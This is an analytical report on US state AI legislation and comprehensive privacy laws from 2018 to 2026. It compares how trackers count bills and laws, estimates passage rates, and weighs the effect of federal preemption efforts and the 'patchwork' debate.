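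Trackers agree much more closely on a narrow subject such as chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) and Engine both count nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and Brennen counts more than 100. Brennen counted 14 chatbot laws by July 1 and Engine at least a dozen, while MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) listed twelve states with such laws in late June. The disagreement over totals therefore seems to come mostly from how each organization defines AI legislation.

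### Did more bills bring more laws?

MultiState is the best source for the trend, because it has published both bills and laws for two full years.

| Year | States with AI bills | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | under 200 | not given | none |
| 2024 | 45 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 50 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |

NCSL's count of private-sector AI bills grew even faster, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP. AI bills are still a small share of state legislation. Winters and Weiland put the share at 0.4 percent, dividing about 1,000 AI bills by the nearly 250,000 bills of "the last legislative year". That divisor appears to be MultiState's total for 2023 and 2024 combined. Using van Erven's national count instead, the share is about 0.9 percent.

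Between 2024 and 2025, the number of AI bills rose by 90 percent and the number of laws by 45 percent. There were 573 more bills but only 45 more laws, or about 8 additional laws for every 100 additional bills, half the 2024 rate. If each bill passed or failed independently, chance alone would produce a fall this large in the overall passage rate about 3 percent of the time. But bills are not independent, because a single committee chair can stop a dozen of them.

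Part of the fall probably comes from the legislative calendar, because 2025 was the first year of a two-year session in most states. MultiState's 2025 figure leaves out any bills that were carried over and passed in 2026, while few states carried bills from 2024 into 2025. California's rate for all bills fell more steeply from 2024 to 2025 than MultiState's rate for AI bills.

The number of laws also rose partly because the four states that meet only in odd-numbered years met in 2025. MultiState names seven AI laws from two of them, Texas and Nevada, so at most 38 of the increase of 45 laws came from states that met in both years. Technology laws in general increased too. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, counted 345 across 48 states in 2025, which was 45 percent more than in 2024 according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers revved up tech policy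 pursuits in ’25* (2025). MultiState found the same percentage increase for AI laws.

MultiState attributes the low passage rate to disagreement among legislators about how to regulate AI and to opposition from industry. Both explanations are plausible, but a 12 percent rate is not by itself evidence of unusual resistance, because MultiState's rule of thumb is that fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law, and van Erven's pooled rate is 16 percent. In MultiState's figures, AI bills passed about as often as other bills in 2024 and somewhat less often in 2025, but in the Vanderbilt figures they passed more often than other bills in 2025.

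Overlapping bills could also explain, more simply, why the number of laws grows more slowly than the number of bills. When a subject becomes popular, several members of one legislature file rival versions of the same idea, and the legislature usually needs to pass only one. The number of laws then depends mostly on how many states act and on how many subjects, while additional bills on a subject mainly lower the share that become law. The annual totals fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because none of the trackers publishes a count of distinct proposals.

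Both AI bills and AI laws increased from 2024 to 2025, although two years are little evidence for a general rule. Applying the 2024 enactment rate to the 1,208 bills in 2025 would have predicted 188 laws, about 30 percent more than were enacted.

### The 2026 sessions

Legislators introduced AI bills quickly in 2026. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) reported more than 150 bills in 19 states by January 13. IAPP reported at least 240 at the start of February, not counting bills carried over from 2025. By March 20, NCSL's tracker listed more than 800 in 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). As most sessions were ending, Engine reported more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Only 46 legislatures met in 2026, so nearly all of them took up AI. CCIA (2026),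 a trade association of technology companies, reached the same conclusion in December but gave no totals.

Engine's figure is at least 24 percent above MultiState's total for 2025. Engine does not name the tracker it used or say whether its count includes bills carried over from 2025, so the true increase in new bills could be smaller. However, Texas had 67 AI bills in Quorum's count for the first half of 2025, and it had none in 2026, so the increase among states that met in both years was larger than the increase in the national totals.

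The number of laws did not rise with the number of bills. NYU's counts allow a comparison at the same date in each year.

| NYU count | By July 1, 2025 | All of 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| States that enacted them | 39 | 46 | 29 |
| Data center laws, counted separately | 27 | 37 | 28 |

The number of AI laws enacted was 10 percent behind the previous year's pace, and the number of states enacting them was down by a quarter. Those states passed an average of 3.8 laws each, up from 3.1 a year earlier.

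Dividing NYU's 109 laws by Engine's 1,500 bills gives 7 percent. This isn't a passage rate for 2026, because it combines laws from one tracker with bills from another and stops at July 1, before some of the most active legislatures had finished. If laws accumulate in the second half of 2026 as they did in 2025, NYU's total for the year will be between 143 and 147, and the ratio will be a little under 10 percent.

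California, which had enacted no AI laws by July 1, could change that estimate considerably. Its legislature considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and sent fewer than half of them to the governor, according to MultiState. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported on September 15, in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, that Governor Newsom had signed several, on chatbots and independent audits, and had not yet acted on the rest. He signed more before his September 30 deadline, including one that requires human review before an employer dismisses someone based on an automated decision. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had until the end of the year to act on the AI bills that her legislature passed in June.

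The most recent full-year totals are for 2025. NYU publishes its annual count each December, and MultiState released its 2025 total only as the 2026 sessions were approaching. For 2026, a forecaster in early December has a bill count of uncertain origin and a five-month-old count of laws.

### Did federal pressure reduce the number of states acting?

The executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband (BEAD) money from states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous. Brennen suggests that these and other federal preemption efforts may have reduced the number of states enacting AI laws and changed what the laws are about, though they did not dramatically reduce the number of laws.

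Legislative calendars explain much of the fall in the number of states enacting AI laws. Of the 21 states that had not enacted one in 2026 by July 1, ten were still in session. Four others, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, did not hold a regular session that year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). The legislatures of the remaining seven met and adjourned without enacting an AI law.

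All four absent states enacted AI laws in 2025, and their sessions had ended by early June, so they are almost certainly among NYU's 39. Without them, the comparison is 35 states in 2025 against 29 in 2026. Even if all ten undecided states went on to enact AI laws, the 2026 total would be 39, still below the 42 that remain from 2025 after removing the same four.

NYU counted 12 fewer AI laws by July 1, 2026 than a year earlier, but the drop may be due entirely to states that held no regular session in 2026. MultiState and FPF together name ten AI laws that three of those states, Texas, Nevada and Montana, enacted in 2025. Winters and Weiland place a fourth, North Dakota, among the leading states for AI laws that year. NYU may not count all of these laws, but if it counts most of them, the states that met in both years enacted about as many AI laws by midyear in 2026 as in 2025.

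The year 2024 is a better comparison because it was the last one with the same set of legislatures. MultiState counted 99 AI laws in 2024, and BSA, a software trade association, counted 113, according to Built In. NYU counted 109 in only the first half of 2026, which suggests that legislatures were enacting AI laws faster than in 2024. Each organization has its own definition of an AI law, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

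Brennen looked for signs that the federal threats had affected some states more than others and found no simple pattern. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control (the governorship and both chambers) had enacted AI laws, compared with 69 percent of states under full Democratic control. States with AI laws had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD funding, and those without had $920.9 million. The gap could mean that states with more money at stake were more cautious, but California accounts for much of it. Moving California into the group with AI laws changes the averages to $779.6 million for that group and $873.7 million for the other. (Brennen's article swaps these two figures, as the arithmetic shows.) Because moving one state roughly halves the gap, the funding difference is weak evidence that the threat worked.

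It is also hard to test whether federal policy changed the subjects of the laws. The order named child safety and data center infrastructure among the areas that federal preemption should spare, and legislators were active in both. Two states enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 did so in the first half of 2026. But companion chatbots had already drawn attention because of reports that they had encouraged self-harm among young users, and Brennen expects that both subjects would have attracted legislators without the order. The number of data center laws rose only from 27 to 28, although many of the new ones tightened control over them, while earlier laws had mostly offered tax breaks.

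A count of laws can also miss the effects of federal pressure. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. The Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit against it, a court paused enforcement, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notice and disclosure, according to Engine. If federal pressure weakened any state AI law, it was probably Colorado's, yet the replacement adds one to the count of AI laws enacted in 2026. Federal pressure may not fully explain the change, though, because Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, before the executive order.

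MultiState wrote in September 2026 that state regulation had stalled early in the year because of federal pressure and industry opposition. It also judged the federal threats ineffective, since the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines and the federal government had filed no lawsuits of its own. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, instead reported that states were increasingly regulating AI in spite of the president's warning. The number of bills supports the AP's description, but the number of states with new laws is more consistent with a stall.

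NYU's figures can't show which influence mattered. The executive order applied to every state at once, so there are no unaffected states for comparison. It also took effect as the calendar changed, in an election year, after many states had passed laws on popular subjects such as deepfakes and had less reason to pass another. A better test would follow the same 46 legislatures through 2024 and 2026 and compare how far similar bills advanced in states with different amounts of federal money at risk.

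The four legislatures that did not meet in 2026 will all meet in 2027. By November 20, 2026, Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills for the session that opens on January 12, according to MultiState. The national total will therefore probably rise in 2027 even if legislators in other states file no more bills than they did in 2026.

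## What the counted AI bills contain

A tracker counts a bill that sets up a study committee the same way as a bill that makes AI companies hire outside auditors, so a total such as 1,208 bills doesn't measure how much regulation legislators proposed. Measuring that requires reading the bills, or at least sorting them by their text, which several groups have tried since 2025. The three reviews that looked for legal duties on private companies all found them in a minority of bills or laws.

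### How many of the bills are about AI

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills* (2025) that roughly 40 percent of the more than 1,000 state AI bills cited by opponents of regulation were not really about AI. He had first asked online, in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, how many of the bills were copies of one another, how closely they concerned AI, how hard they would be to comply with and how many had passed. Someone sent him a list of slightly more than 200 state measures that a federal ban might block, but it didn't answer his questions, so he went through bills himself and reviewed other people's analyses.

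That figure depends on which bills the reader considers AI bills. MultiState counts state budgets with a single AI grant and bills on testing self-driving cars as AI-related, but a reader could reasonably exclude either kind.

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025), Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union used a written rule to decide which bills to count. They searched a public database for bills that state legislators and members of Congress introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. A bill qualified if it contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase for automated decisions, or if it had enough other keywords, such as "deep fake" or "facial recognition", relative to its length. The length test removed an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. The team also dropped about 89 budget bills,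 because they cover too many subjects, and Puerto Rico's bills, which are in Spanish. That left 1,804 bills, of which 1,564 were from the states and the District of Columbia.

A bill qualifies under this rule if it mentions "artificial intelligence" even once, so the sample still contains bills that have little to do with AI. One of the team's examples of a health bill is a Virginia proposal to keep a licensed physician on duty in every emergency department. A reader applying Adler's test would probably have discarded it.

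The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favors strong child-safety rules for technology, treated budgets differently. The institute's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) analyzed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025, drawn mainly from lists by MultiState and NCSL. It kept 43 laws with AI spending in them, to show how states invest in AI as well as how they regulate it, and left out laws on automated vehicles.

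### What subjects they cover

Pham and colleagues sorted their bills with topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. The software produced 12 topics and gave each bill a probability of belonging to each. The team assigned a bill to every topic where its probability was at least 25 percent, set aside 45 bills that fit none, and merged the 12 topics by hand into seven categories.

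| Category | State bills | Share of the 1,564 state bills |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 32% |
| AI task forces | 409 | 26% |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 18% |
| AI and education | 277 | 18% |
| AI and health | 170 | 11% |
| AI and law enforcement | 133 | 9% |
| Social media safety | 96 | 6% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a bill can belong to several categories. The third category is the closest to what people usually mean by AI regulation. It covers bills that would require developers and users of AI in high-risk areas to carry out audits or impact assessments, or to notify the people affected. But the software sorts bills by their vocabulary, not by whether they impose a duty. For example, a New York bill is in the first category even though it would require providers of generative AI to label the origin of their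 output. The 18 percent could therefore be too low, or too high if some of the 288 bills use the vocabulary of regulation without requiring anything.

Many more bills concern government in other classifications. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), a student-led review of NCSL's data, puts 223 bills under public-sector governance, which covers how agencies buy, use and oversee AI. The next largest categories are consumer protection (113), transparency and labeling (91), child safety (72), and biometrics and deepfakes (64). Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School classified 888 bills from 2019 through 2024 and found 296 on government use of AI and 264 on private-sector use.

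The number of deepfake bills depends heavily on how the coder defines the category. MultiState counted 65 deepfake laws in 2025, but the Florida team placed only 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes combined, so dividing the first count by the second would give a passage rate above 100 percent. The Florida team probably put bills on sexual images of children under child safety and bills on labels for synthetic media under transparency.

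### How many put duties on companies

Adler estimated that about 90 percent of the bills that really concern AI set no specific requirements for AI developers, and that some would help the industry. By his estimates, about 600 of every 1,000 bills counted concern AI, and about 60 would bind developers. He also estimated that about 80 percent of bills fail, which would leave about 12 laws.

Adler said he would be surprised if more than about 40 of the bills proposed each year mattered for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Two other estimates are consistent with his. Winters and Weiland reported that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said only a few dozen of the 1,000-plus bills were substantive regulation. Gluck and colleagues classified 2.9 percent of their 210 bills under frontier and foundation models and 5.4 percent under AI safety, or at most about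 20 bills in total.

Adler's 90 percent figure concerns only developers. Under that test, a law that stops insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm doesn't count as regulation, although it restricts insurers. MultiState's review of 2025 laws includes such cases because it looks for mandates on both private developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them. In November 2025, MultiState sorted the 136 laws it had counted by then.

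| What the law does | Laws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mandate on developers | 4 | California's SB 53, under which large frontier developers must publish a safety framework |
| Narrow mandate on developers, usually on deployers too | 6 | New York's rules for companion chatbots |
| Broad mandate on deployers | 1 | Utah's disclosure rules for AI use |
| Narrow mandate on deployers | 15 | Nebraska's limit on denying care by algorithm alone |
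| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | Texas's rule on removing sexual deepfakes |
| Mandate on government only | 19 | California's rule that police disclose AI-written reports |
| No mandate | 26 | Mississippi's AI task force |

The first four rows contain 26 laws, or 19 percent of the total. Ten of them bind developers, close to the 12 that Adler's shares imply. This is somewhat reassuring, though Adler's figures are rounded and a change of a few points in any of them would change the result. Legislators also introduced about a dozen bills in 2025 with broad mandates on deployers, but none of the bills that targeted algorithmic discrimination, as Colorado's 2024 law did, was enacted.

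Someone else classifying the same 136 laws could easily reach a different number. The one broad deployer mandate, Utah's SB 332, only extends the life of a 2024 law. New Mexico's HB 178 is counted because it requires the state nursing board to write standards for AI, but it sets none itself. Dropping both would reduce the 26 to 24. MultiState also left out the Texas deepfake law in the table, which gives apps and websites 72 hours to take down sexual deepfakes after a reasonable request. Yet it included two laws on similar services, a California law on liability for enabling deepfake pornography and a Texas law on age checks for tools that make sexual images.

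Hayden describes the 26 laws MultiState counted as having "directly regulated AI companies", a broader claim than MultiState's finding. Sixteen of the 26 impose mandates on deployers, including health insurers, utilities and food delivery platforms. If "AI companies" means the firms that build the systems, the number is closer to ten.

Hayden counts 33 laws with rules specific to developers or deployers, or 12 percent of the 276. He says they came from only 12 states in three years, while MultiState's 26 laws came from 13 states in 2025 alone. He must therefore have rejected at least one law that MultiState accepted, and probably several, because his 33 also cover 2023 and 2024. The PDF of his brief gives 26 laws in 14 states on high-risk automated decisions, while the web page gives 24 in 13.

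Narrower lists of bills give a stronger impression of regulation. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* covers 260 measures from 2025 and reports that "prohibit" and "disclosure" were among the most frequent words in the bill summaries. But word counts don't show who would have to comply. A bill that prohibits deepfakes usually applies to the person who makes one, and a disclosure bill may apply to a political campaign.

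### The bill count in the fight over preemption

The number of bills became an argument for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In May 2025, Frazier and Thierer (2025) pointed out in *1,000 AI Bills* that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills, some of them federal, in little more than four months, or almost eight a day. They asked Congress to override state AI rules or pause new ones. The 1,000 included many bills that they acknowledged would fail, as well as bills they praised, which would study AI or promote its use in government.

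The U.S. House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

People described the same thousand bills in increasingly strong terms. Frazier and Thierer mostly called them "AI-related" bills. In July, the law firm Goodwin's client note *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) called them "AI regulatory bills". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said states had proposed "more than 1,000 AI laws", though it added that only some would impose significant costs on out-of-state companies.

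The number also appeared in a draft executive order that leaked on November 20, 2025. The White House seemed to set the draft aside while Congress considered a moratorium again and failed again to pass one, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on December 11. The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" but gives no bill count. The White House fact sheet published with it still cited the 1,000 bills and described them as "creating a patchwork of rules", although bills create no rules unless they become law. At the signing, David Sacks described all of the bills as attempts "to regulate AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

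Under the order, the administration's proposal to Congress must spare lawful state rules on child safety, data centers, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. In the University of Florida's count, public-sector governance and child safety account for 295 bills, about a quarter of the 2025 total. The Florida themes match these exemptions only roughly, since they weren't designed around the order, but they suggest that a sizable part of the "patchwork" consisted of bills the White House was willing to leave alone.

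The order did not cancel any state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. In March 2026 the White House published the framework it wanted Congress to enact. According to Hayden, Sacks defended it by citing 1,200 AI bills introduced that year. The source of that number is unclear. It is very close to MultiState's total for 2025, and NCSL had counted just over 800 bills for 2026 a few days earlier. A count that included bills carried over from 2025 could have reached 1,200.

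Hayden's reply also contains a mistake, since he writes that 33 laws hardly amount to a dangerous patchwork of "1,200" laws, but Sacks was citing bills.

### The case that a patchwork is forming

The best argument that states are creating a patchwork doesn't require most of the bills to pass. A company operating nationwide can't know in January which of several hundred bills will become law, and amendments can turn a harmless bill into a costly one, so it has to watch them all or pay someone who does. MultiState tracks bills for hundreds of clients. Large companies can absorb this expense more easily than startups, and Frazier and Thierer and the Free State Foundation both stress the same point about compliance with state rules in general.

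A few laws in large states can also set rules for the whole country. Frazier and Thierer cite California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Many leading AI developers are in California, so the bill would in effect have governed models that people use everywhere. They also argue that if even a handful of states passed versions of New York's RAISE Act, developers would need different auditors in different states, each applying different standards.

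That prediction looks somewhat better now than it did in May 2025. CCIA reported in December 2026 that Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits of certain large frontier developers. California accounts for eight of the 26 laws with private mandates in MultiState's 2025 review, more than any other state. Winters and Weiland, who oppose preemption, rank California twelfth by the number of AI laws signed in 2025. But their data stop on August 11, before Newsom had acted on most of that year's AI bills, and their ranking counts a law creating a task force the same as SB 53.

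Third, Frazier and Thierer note that bills define "artificial intelligence" and "developer" differently and use phrases such as "reasonable care" whose meaning in AI development is unsettled. CCIA (2025) warned of a patchwork, and its 2026 report adds that companies face varying obligations and enforcement standards. Hayden rejects the patchwork label but notes that "high risk" means different things in different bills and that enforcement varies. New Hampshire's attorney general can sue under that state's chatbot law, a Utah agency can fine businesses that fail to disclose AI use, and California lets individuals sue over companion chatbots.

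### Proposals, duties and conflicts

Winters and Weiland answer that a proposal is not an obligation, and most proposals fail. This is a good reply to the fact sheet but a weaker one to Frazier and Thierer, whose concern about auditors applies even if only a handful of bills become law. It also doesn't answer the monitoring argument, because a company has to track a bill before anyone knows whether it will fail. But monitoring is probably much cheaper than compliance, and companies in other regulated industries already do it.

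Adler's second reply, which is harder to answer, is that if state laws would contradict each other, critics should point out the contradictions instead of implying them with a number. Two state laws contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids. Most examples in the patchwork literature are laws that differ without contradicting each other. A developer that has to hire two auditors, or follow the stricter of two disclosure rules, pays more but can obey both states. Neither Frazier and Thierer nor the Free State Foundation names a pair of enacted laws that contradict each other. The foundation says only that a company "could theoretically face 51 different pieces of legislation" on the same activity. The executive order alleges that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, but that would conflict with federal policy, not with another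 state's law.

Hayden argues that state laws show a national consensus because legislatures keep acting on the same concerns. He counts 82 deepfake laws in 38 states. Laws with similar aims can still have incompatible text, and the Brown and ACLU team's data suggest that the text often differs. Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 bills with three model bills, which are templates for legislators to copy. One reportedly came from the software company Workday, one from a civil rights group, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative association of state legislators. The team called a bill highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of a model's sentences, and found at most 25 such bills. Legislators may have copied from sources the team didn't test. Frazier and Thierer describe a working group, with members from more than 45 states, that coordinated the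 leading bills on algorithmic discrimination.

Settling the dispute would require comparing the enacted laws that govern the same activity, and there are few enough to make that practical. The executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to evaluate existing state AI laws and identify the onerous ones. That evaluation could have been a start, but the department missed the deadline.

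## Comprehensive privacy bills, 2018 to 2026

A comprehensive privacy law gives a state's consumers general rights over their personal data, such as the right to see it, correct it or have a company delete it, and applies across most industries. California passed the first in 2018, and 23 states had one by November 2026. These laws are easier to track than AI laws because a state normally passes one and afterwards only amends it. A list of the states and the dates they acted therefore shows how the laws spread.

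### Bills and new laws by year

IAPP's counts of comprehensive privacy bills go back to 2018. Its *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2024) covers the years through July 2024. LexisNexis' *Consumer and Privacy Watchdog Groups Continue to Ding State Consumer Data Privacy* (2025) gives IAPP's count as of April 30, 2025. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) lists the four laws of 2026 but doesn't count the bills.

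| Year | Bills, by IAPP's count | New laws | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | California |
| 2019 | 16 | 0 | none |
| 2020 | 24 | 0 | none |
| 2021 | 29 | 2 | Virginia, Colorado |
| 2022 | 59 | 2 | Utah, Connecticut |
| 2023 | 59 | 7 | Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Montana, Texas, Oregon, Delaware |
| 2024 | 41 | 7 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island |
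| 2025 | 39 by April 30 | 0 | none |
| 2026 | not given | 4 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont |

IAPP's chart shows one enactment in 2020, the California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved by ballot initiative that November to strengthen the state's 2018 law. The table leaves it out because no legislature passed it and California already had a law.

The bill counts are approximate. The previous year's edition, IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* on the 2023 session, gives 15 bills for 2019 and 54 for 2023 in its text, but 16 and 59 in its chart. The text refers to bills "introduced" and the chart to bills "considered", so the chart may include bills carried over from the year before, though IAPP doesn't explain the difference. Other organizations counted more bills. BSA's *2024 State Privacy Legislative Summary* (2024) counted 59 comprehensive bills in 25 states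 for 2024, 18 more than IAPP. NCSL counted 75 for 2022, according to *State Legislative Sessions Underscore the Need for a National Privacy Framework* by CAGW, a group that campaigns against government waste.

Grouping laws by the year they were signed can also be misleading. New Jersey's law was signed on January 16, 2024, but the bill was from the legislature's 2022–23 session. Counting by session instead would give eight laws for 2023 and six for 2024.

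From 2018 through 2024, legislatures passed 19 of the 230 bills on IAPP's chart, or 8 percent. That is about half of van Erven's pooled rate for all state bills in 2026.

### Why some lists include Florida

Published totals of state comprehensive privacy laws often differ by one because not all trackers count Florida's 2023 Digital Bill of Rights. Most of its provisions apply only to companies with more than $1 billion in global annual revenue that also earn at least half their revenue from online advertising, run a smart speaker service, or run an app store with at least 250,000 apps.

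IAPP considers a law comprehensive only if it is broad in the data and people it protects, the companies it binds and the rights it grants. Florida's law binds too few companies, so IAPP leaves it out. Four of the seven other trackers IAPP checked also excluded Florida. None of the seven counted Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which covers many kinds of company but protects only health data.

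The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) includes Florida and counts 24 states, while Jones counts 23. Similarly, Bloomberg Law's *Recent Lull in State Privacy Laws, Explained* (2026) counted 21 laws in April 2026, just after Oklahoma enacted its law, when IAPP's definition would have given 20. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025), an FPF report, leaves Florida out but notes that the state's attorney general took action against a television streaming platform in October 2025. Francis may reclassify the law if enforcement shows that it applies more broadly than its text suggests.

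### The enactment rate per state

The annual enactment rate per state is the number of states that pass their first comprehensive privacy law in a year, divided by the number that had none when the year began. At the start of 2023, 45 states had none. Seven of them passed one that year, so the rate was 7/45, or 15.6 percent.

| Year | States without a law on January 1 | First laws | Rate per state | Rate per bill (IAPP) |
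|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 2019 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2020 | 49 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2021 | 49 | 2 | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 47 | 2 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 45 | 7 | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| 2024 | 38 | 7 | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 31 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2026 | 31 | 4 | 12.9% | not known |

The rate per state is more useful here because a state needs only one comprehensive law. The 59 bills BSA counted in 2024 came from 25 states, so even if every one had passed a law, the rate per bill would have been only 42 percent. Between 2021 and 2022, the number of bills doubled while the number of laws stayed at two, which halved the rate per bill but barely changed the rate per state. Maryland passed its law in 2024 after four years of failed bills, each of which lowers the rate per bill.

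The rate per state also depends much less on who is counting. For 2024, the rate per bill is 17 percent with IAPP's count and 12 percent with BSA's, while including Florida changes the rate per state only from 18.4 to 18.9 percent. The rate per state can also be calculated for 2026, for which there is no full count of bills.

Nevada and North Dakota had no comprehensive law in 2024 or 2026, and their legislatures hold no regular session in even years. Excluding them raises the rate to 19.4 percent for 2024 and 13.8 percent for 2026. All 31 states without a law held sessions in 2025, so a lack of sessions does not explain why none of them enacted one that year.

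The rate averaged 9 percent from 2021 to 2026, but no single year was close to that, so the average would have been a poor forecast for any of them. The rate was lower than average in 2021, 2022 and 2025 and higher in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

The rate treats all states without a law as equally likely to pass one, but they aren't. IAPP (2022) tracked how far privacy bills got in that year's sessions. Legislatures in 29 states and the District of Columbia had bills before them. Committees in 23 states held hearings, and committees in 14 approved a bill. In seven states a bill passed at least one chamber, and two of them, Connecticut and Utah, enacted laws.

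The article names the other five as Indiana, Iowa, Wisconsin, Oklahoma and Florida. Indiana and Iowa passed laws the next year, as did Florida, whose law is narrower. Oklahoma passed one in 2026 after about seven years of attempts, and Wisconsin still has no law. Passing one chamber was a good sign that a state would eventually enact a law, but it did not reliably show when.

### Washington's failed bill and Virginia's version of it

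California passed the first comprehensive privacy law, but no other state copied it. According to Francis, 18 of the 19 laws in force or awaiting their effective dates in December 2025 follow the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never enacted. State senator Reuven Carlyle sponsored the bill. The state Senate passed a version in March 2019, and legislators revised it over several more sessions.

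Under the Washington model, a company usually needs a person's consent before processing sensitive data, such as health information, and only the attorney general enforces the law. California instead lets people tell a company to limit its use of that data, and a separate privacy agency shares enforcement with the attorney general.

Francis suggests that California's law was too unstable to copy. Campaigners withdrew a similar ballot initiative when the legislature passed the law in a hurry. Voters then amended it in 2020, and regulators kept adding rules. He also mentions coordinated lobbying for the Washington model.

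Virginia was the first state to enact a version of the Washington bill, in March 2021, and businesses came to prefer its text. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, which drew on confidential company documents, reported that Amazon wrote the Virginia bill after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over five years. Issue One (2023), an advocacy group critical of the technology industry, also attributes the draft to an Amazon lobbyist. Both accounts are consistent with the bill being based on Washington's, since a lobbyist can adapt an existing text.

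Later states could choose a stricter or looser version. Virginia defines a "sale" of data as an exchange for money, while Colorado's definition also covers exchanges for anything else of value, so more kinds of data sharing count as sales there. Colorado and Connecticut also require companies to honor opt-out signals from a user's browser. Utah chose a looser version that dropped the consent requirement for sensitive data.

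In 2022 business lobbyists began promoting trimmed versions of Virginia's law in states with Republican legislatures, instead of only opposing stricter bills elsewhere. IAPP's article on that year names Utah, Indiana, Iowa, Wisconsin, Louisiana, Kentucky and Tennessee as states that considered such bills. Six of these seven had a comprehensive law by the end of 2026, compared with 14 of the other 40 states that had none when 2022 began. The gap is large, but the seven states are examples rather than a random sample, and some of the six passed a different bill from the one they considered in 2022.

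Kentucky shows why a widely used text appeals to legislators. For years, Senator Whitney Westerfield had proposed bills stricter than other states' laws, and one passed the Senate in 2023. In 2024 the legislature chose a rival bill that copied Virginia's law, mainly because members wanted Kentucky's law to be consistent with other states' laws. The same year, Nebraska copied Texas's law and New Hampshire copied an early version of Connecticut's, so both also adopted compromises that another state had already made.

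The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, published a model privacy act in 2021. Legislators in Oklahoma, Nebraska and the District of Columbia introduced it, but none of the bills got further than a hearing. Virginia's text had the advantage over the commission's that a state had already enacted it and large companies were comfortable with it.

Some legislators have tried to move away from the Washington model. Maryland's 2024 law forbids the sale of sensitive data and lets companies collect it only when strictly necessary for a product the consumer requested. Keir Lamont and David Stauss, writing for IAPP (2024), suggested that the year might end the model's dominance, but so far it hasn't. Francis still places Maryland's law within the Washington framework. In *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),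 an advocacy group that opposed Oklahoma's 2026 bill, describes the bill as mirroring Virginia's. Partway through the 2026 sessions, MLex's *Despite US state privacy bills' strong start, business-friendly proposals prevail* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the year as a whole.

### Private lawsuits

A private right of action lets individuals, not only the state, sue a company for breaking the law. According to Francis, Washington never enacted its own bill mainly because of disagreement over whether to include this right. Legislators there tried again in 2025 with a bill that included it. Business groups opposed the bill vigorously, and it died in committee within a few weeks (Foley, 2026, *The Proliferation Everyone Expected Didn't Happen*).

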